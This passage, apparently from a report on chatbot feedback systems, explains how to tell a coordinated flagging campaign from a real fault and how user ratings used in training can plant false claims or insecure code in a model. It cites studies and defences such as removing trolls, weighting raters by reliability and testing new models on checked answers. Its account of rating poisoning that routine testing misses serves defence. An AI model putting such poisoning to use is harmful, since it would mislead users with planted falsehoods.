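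A sudden rise in flags could come from a campaign or from a real fault that affects many people at once. Several signs can help distinguish the two.

| Sign | Suggests a campaign | Suggests a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rise | After a call to action elsewhere | After a release or software change |
| Accounts | Many new or rarely used | The usual mix |
| Requests | Nearly identical | Varied wording |
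| Where flags rise | One topic, on every model version | One version, feature or group of servers |
| Replay | Answers hold up | Fault recurs |
| Random audit | No increase in faults | Same fault in unflagged answers |

The first four signs can mislead. If someone posts a screenshot of a real fault, thousands of people may try the same request and flag the result. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT's feedback features collect individual responses and effectively discourage collective feedback. People who share a grievance therefore have to organise elsewhere, and their flags may look like an attack.

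People who send many reports are not necessarily saboteurs either. One Instagram user in Etienne and Çelebi's data made 1,175 reports about 37 posts. Ten of those posts were in the sample, and fact-checkers had confirmed eight of the ten as misinformation. Blocking heavy reporters would have excluded this valuable source.

Replay and random audits are more reliable because they test the answers rather than the people who flagged them. The company should fix a real fault even if users organised the complaints, but it can no longer use the number of flags to estimate how common the fault is. Counting accounts as well as flags would limit the distortion. If 50 accounts send 40 flags each in a day, they add 2,000 flags to a baseline of 5,000, but only 50 to the count of accounts.

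### Ratings that change the model

Misleading ratings can do more lasting damage if a company trains its model on user ratings, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred ratings from one ordinary user could make small open models favour particular false claims or less secure code. The models' scores on a general test hardly changed, so routine testing might not reveal the problem. A large number of honest ratings did not reliably cancel the effect.

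The effect was often much weaker when the models wrote freely than when they chose between two statements. Hillel and colleagues also could not test the safeguards in commercial systems. Their experiments show that training on ratings can plant false information in a model, but they do not show that one user could do this to ChatGPT.

Removing hostile raters works well if the company can identify them. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), half of the simulated contributors were trolls. A classifier trained on everyone's labels had an error rate of 31%, which fell to 8% when the researchers removed the trolls' data. The 8% is a best case, because the researchers knew who the trolls were.

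*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating each rater's reliability and giving unreliable raters less influence during training. The method uses several people's ratings of the same answer, which a chatbot provider seldom has. It also works best with a record of who gave each rating. One of the study's two datasets lacked this record, and the researchers acknowledge that their substitute may have added noise. Privacy rules could also leave a provider without this record. Anthropic, for example, separates feedback from users' identities before using it.

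An earlier proposal, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), defines a form of training in which raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences. This would discourage exaggeration, but it wouldn't necessarily stop someone who sincerely wants the model to repeat a falsehood, because they can pursue that goal by rating honestly.

A company could also test each newly trained model before accepting it. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and Biswas, 2026) does this for a search system whose users share updates to a ranking model. Each user's software accepts an update only if the updated model explains that user's past clicks better than the current one does. A chatbot provider could compare the old and new models on answers that trusted reviewers have checked. Since a planted falsehood may affect only one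 subject, the comparison should include the subjects on which a few accounts supplied most of the ratings.
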